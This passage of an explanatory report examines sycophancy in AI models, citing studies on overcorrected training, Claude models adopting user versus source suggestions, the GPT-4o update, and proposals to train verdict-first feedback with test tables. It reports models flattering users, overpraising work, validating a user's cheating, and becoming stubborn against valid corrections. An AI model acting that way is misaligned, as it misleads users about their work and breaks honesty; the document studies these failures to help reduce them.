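The number of training rounds strongly affects how often a model endorses users. After one round, one version of the model endorsed users in 83% of the replies that took a side on requests for advice. That fell to 70% after two rounds and 45% after three, below the human rate of about 51%. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that more rounds would lower the rate further, because the simulated people are only a stand-in for good judgement. A developer who measured only sycophancy would count every round as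 an improvement, even those that made the model unfairly harsh.

The researchers also trained a model to take no side. On statements about harmful intentions, it gave an explicit verdict in 0.6% of replies, compared with 15.7% before training and 85.5% with PlurPO. It still comforted people. When a user mentioned cheating on a girlfriend, it said the user's feelings were valid and did not address the cheating. A neutral model like this would describe the applicant's letter politely and let her conclude that it was fine.

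When a model gives feedback on work, the person affected is usually whoever will read that work. A simulated museum manager could veto a reply that calls the cover letter "ready to send", and a simulated loan officer could do the same for the café owner's application. Nobody has tested this. PlurPO would also need changes, because its simulated people react only to whether a reply approves or criticises, so a reply that rejected the letter for the wrong reason would pass.

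A model can also become less sycophantic by becoming stubborn. Suppose the assistant tells the applicant that her letter should mention the museum, and she answers that the application form has a separate box for that. A good assistant would withdraw the criticism. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested how readily models change their answers for good and bad reasons. Models were given factual questions along with a suggested answer, either from the user or from a source described as reliable, such as a textbook. In half the cases, the suggestion was right and the model's first answer was wrong.

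| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted the reliable source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks much better when only sycophancy is measured, but it also rejected most credible suggestions. Telling models not to be sycophantic had a similar effect. Although the instructions mentioned only the user, the models also became less willing to accept claims from reliable sources, and this decline was closely correlated with the decline in sycophancy (0.87 for the four leading models tested). In two smaller models, the researchers then switched off 1,000 weights that supported sycophantic answers. This made the models less sycophantic but also less likely to accept valid corrections, while their general abilities stayed about the same.

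The researchers found no consistent evidence that the mechanism behind false agreement on factual questions also causes models to overpraise users' work. Training against false agreement may therefore do little to reduce flattery, and a model trained not to flatter may not become stubborn. Developers have to measure false agreement and flattery separately.

### Verdict first, then wording

OpenAI and Anthropic already ask their models for honest feedback in their published rules. In February 2025, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown-up mode* quotes its aim for the assistant to be "a firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise". The GPT-4o update broke that rule two months later. *SpecEval* (2025) uses this case to show how far models can depart from their developers' guidelines. OpenAI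 has since built tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec, and Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe them in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. The latest revision of the Model Spec, from August 2026, clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model not to flatter people or encourage reliance for its own sake, and to be tactful without being dishonest.

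The rules don't specify how to train a model to be both honest and pleasant. The evidence favours training it to decide on its verdict and corrections first, then choose the wording. The verdict and corrections had the clearest effects on what people did and how well they did it, while friendlier wording mostly changed how they felt about the feedback.

Models should reach a verdict before choosing how to word it, because warmth can alter the verdict. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Isley and colleagues found that verdicts shifted towards the user when they told models to be more receptive, but hardly at all when a model only reworded a comment that already contained a verdict. Developers can therefore split the work into two steps, first identifying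 what is wrong with the draft and then deciding how to say it.

For the first step, developers need drafts with known faults. They can plant faults in good drafts, as Bo and colleagues did with computer programs, or have several experts mark real ones. They should reward the model for finding serious faults and reduce its reward for inventing them. Some of the drafts should be ready as they are, or the model will learn to criticize every draft. Where experts disagree, the model should learn to express doubt instead of picking a side.

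User ratings can then help to choose among replies that have passed this step. That is safer than adding ratings to accuracy in a single score, as a simple example shows:

score = accuracy + w × rating

Suppose the reward is accuracy plus w times the user's rating. A flattering reply has an accuracy of 0 and a rating of 0.9, while an honest reply has an accuracy of 1 and a rating of 0.6. The flattering reply scores higher once w exceeds about 3.3, and a developer who adds one popular signal after another may pass that point without noticing. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o, in which new signals weakened the main one, fits this pattern. If ratings count only among accurate replies, a high rating cannot make up for a false verdict.

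Developers should train models to keep phrasing suggestions as "you could" rather than as commands, since people resist orders even from a chatbot. Models should also keep praise that points to something in the draft and drop remarks about the writer's talent. Users can reasonably choose between a friendly and an efficient style, as long as the style changes nothing else. Developers can check this by changing one detail at a time and asking for feedback again.

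| What changes | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The user adds "I'm really proud of this" | Same verdict and corrections |
| The style setting goes from "Efficient" to "Friendly" | Same verdict and corrections, in warmer words |
| The prompt gives the writer a different race or sex | Same verdict, corrections and amount of praise |
| The user explains that the form has a separate box about the museum | The model withdraws that criticism |
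| The user adds a good paragraph about the museum | The model approves the letter if nothing else is wrong |

A model that always flatters fails the last two tests only if the developer starts with a weak letter and checks that the model criticised it. A stubborn model passes the first three tests and fails the fourth, so a developer who ran only the tests for sycophancy would miss its stubbornness.

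Tests like these can't show what people do with the feedback. To find out, a developer would have to randomly assign users to one of two versions of an assistant and follow them for months. OpenAI already runs such comparisons before a launch, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. It would also need to measure how many serious faults people correct, how independent judges grade the revised work, and what share of everyone assigned, including those who leave, bring another draft. This requires looking at people's drafts, so the comparison should include only users who agree to it, and they may be more serious about their writing than most. Finding enough users is unlikely to be a problem, since detecting even a very small effect of tone (d = 0.1) takes about 1,600 people in each group, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by the spring of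 2025.

If the honest version leads to better work but fewer people return to it, the developer can try other changes before softening the verdict. The model could put the most important correction first, combine repeated criticisms, or mention a real strength it had left out. The developer can test each change with the same comparison, keeping the verdict fixed.
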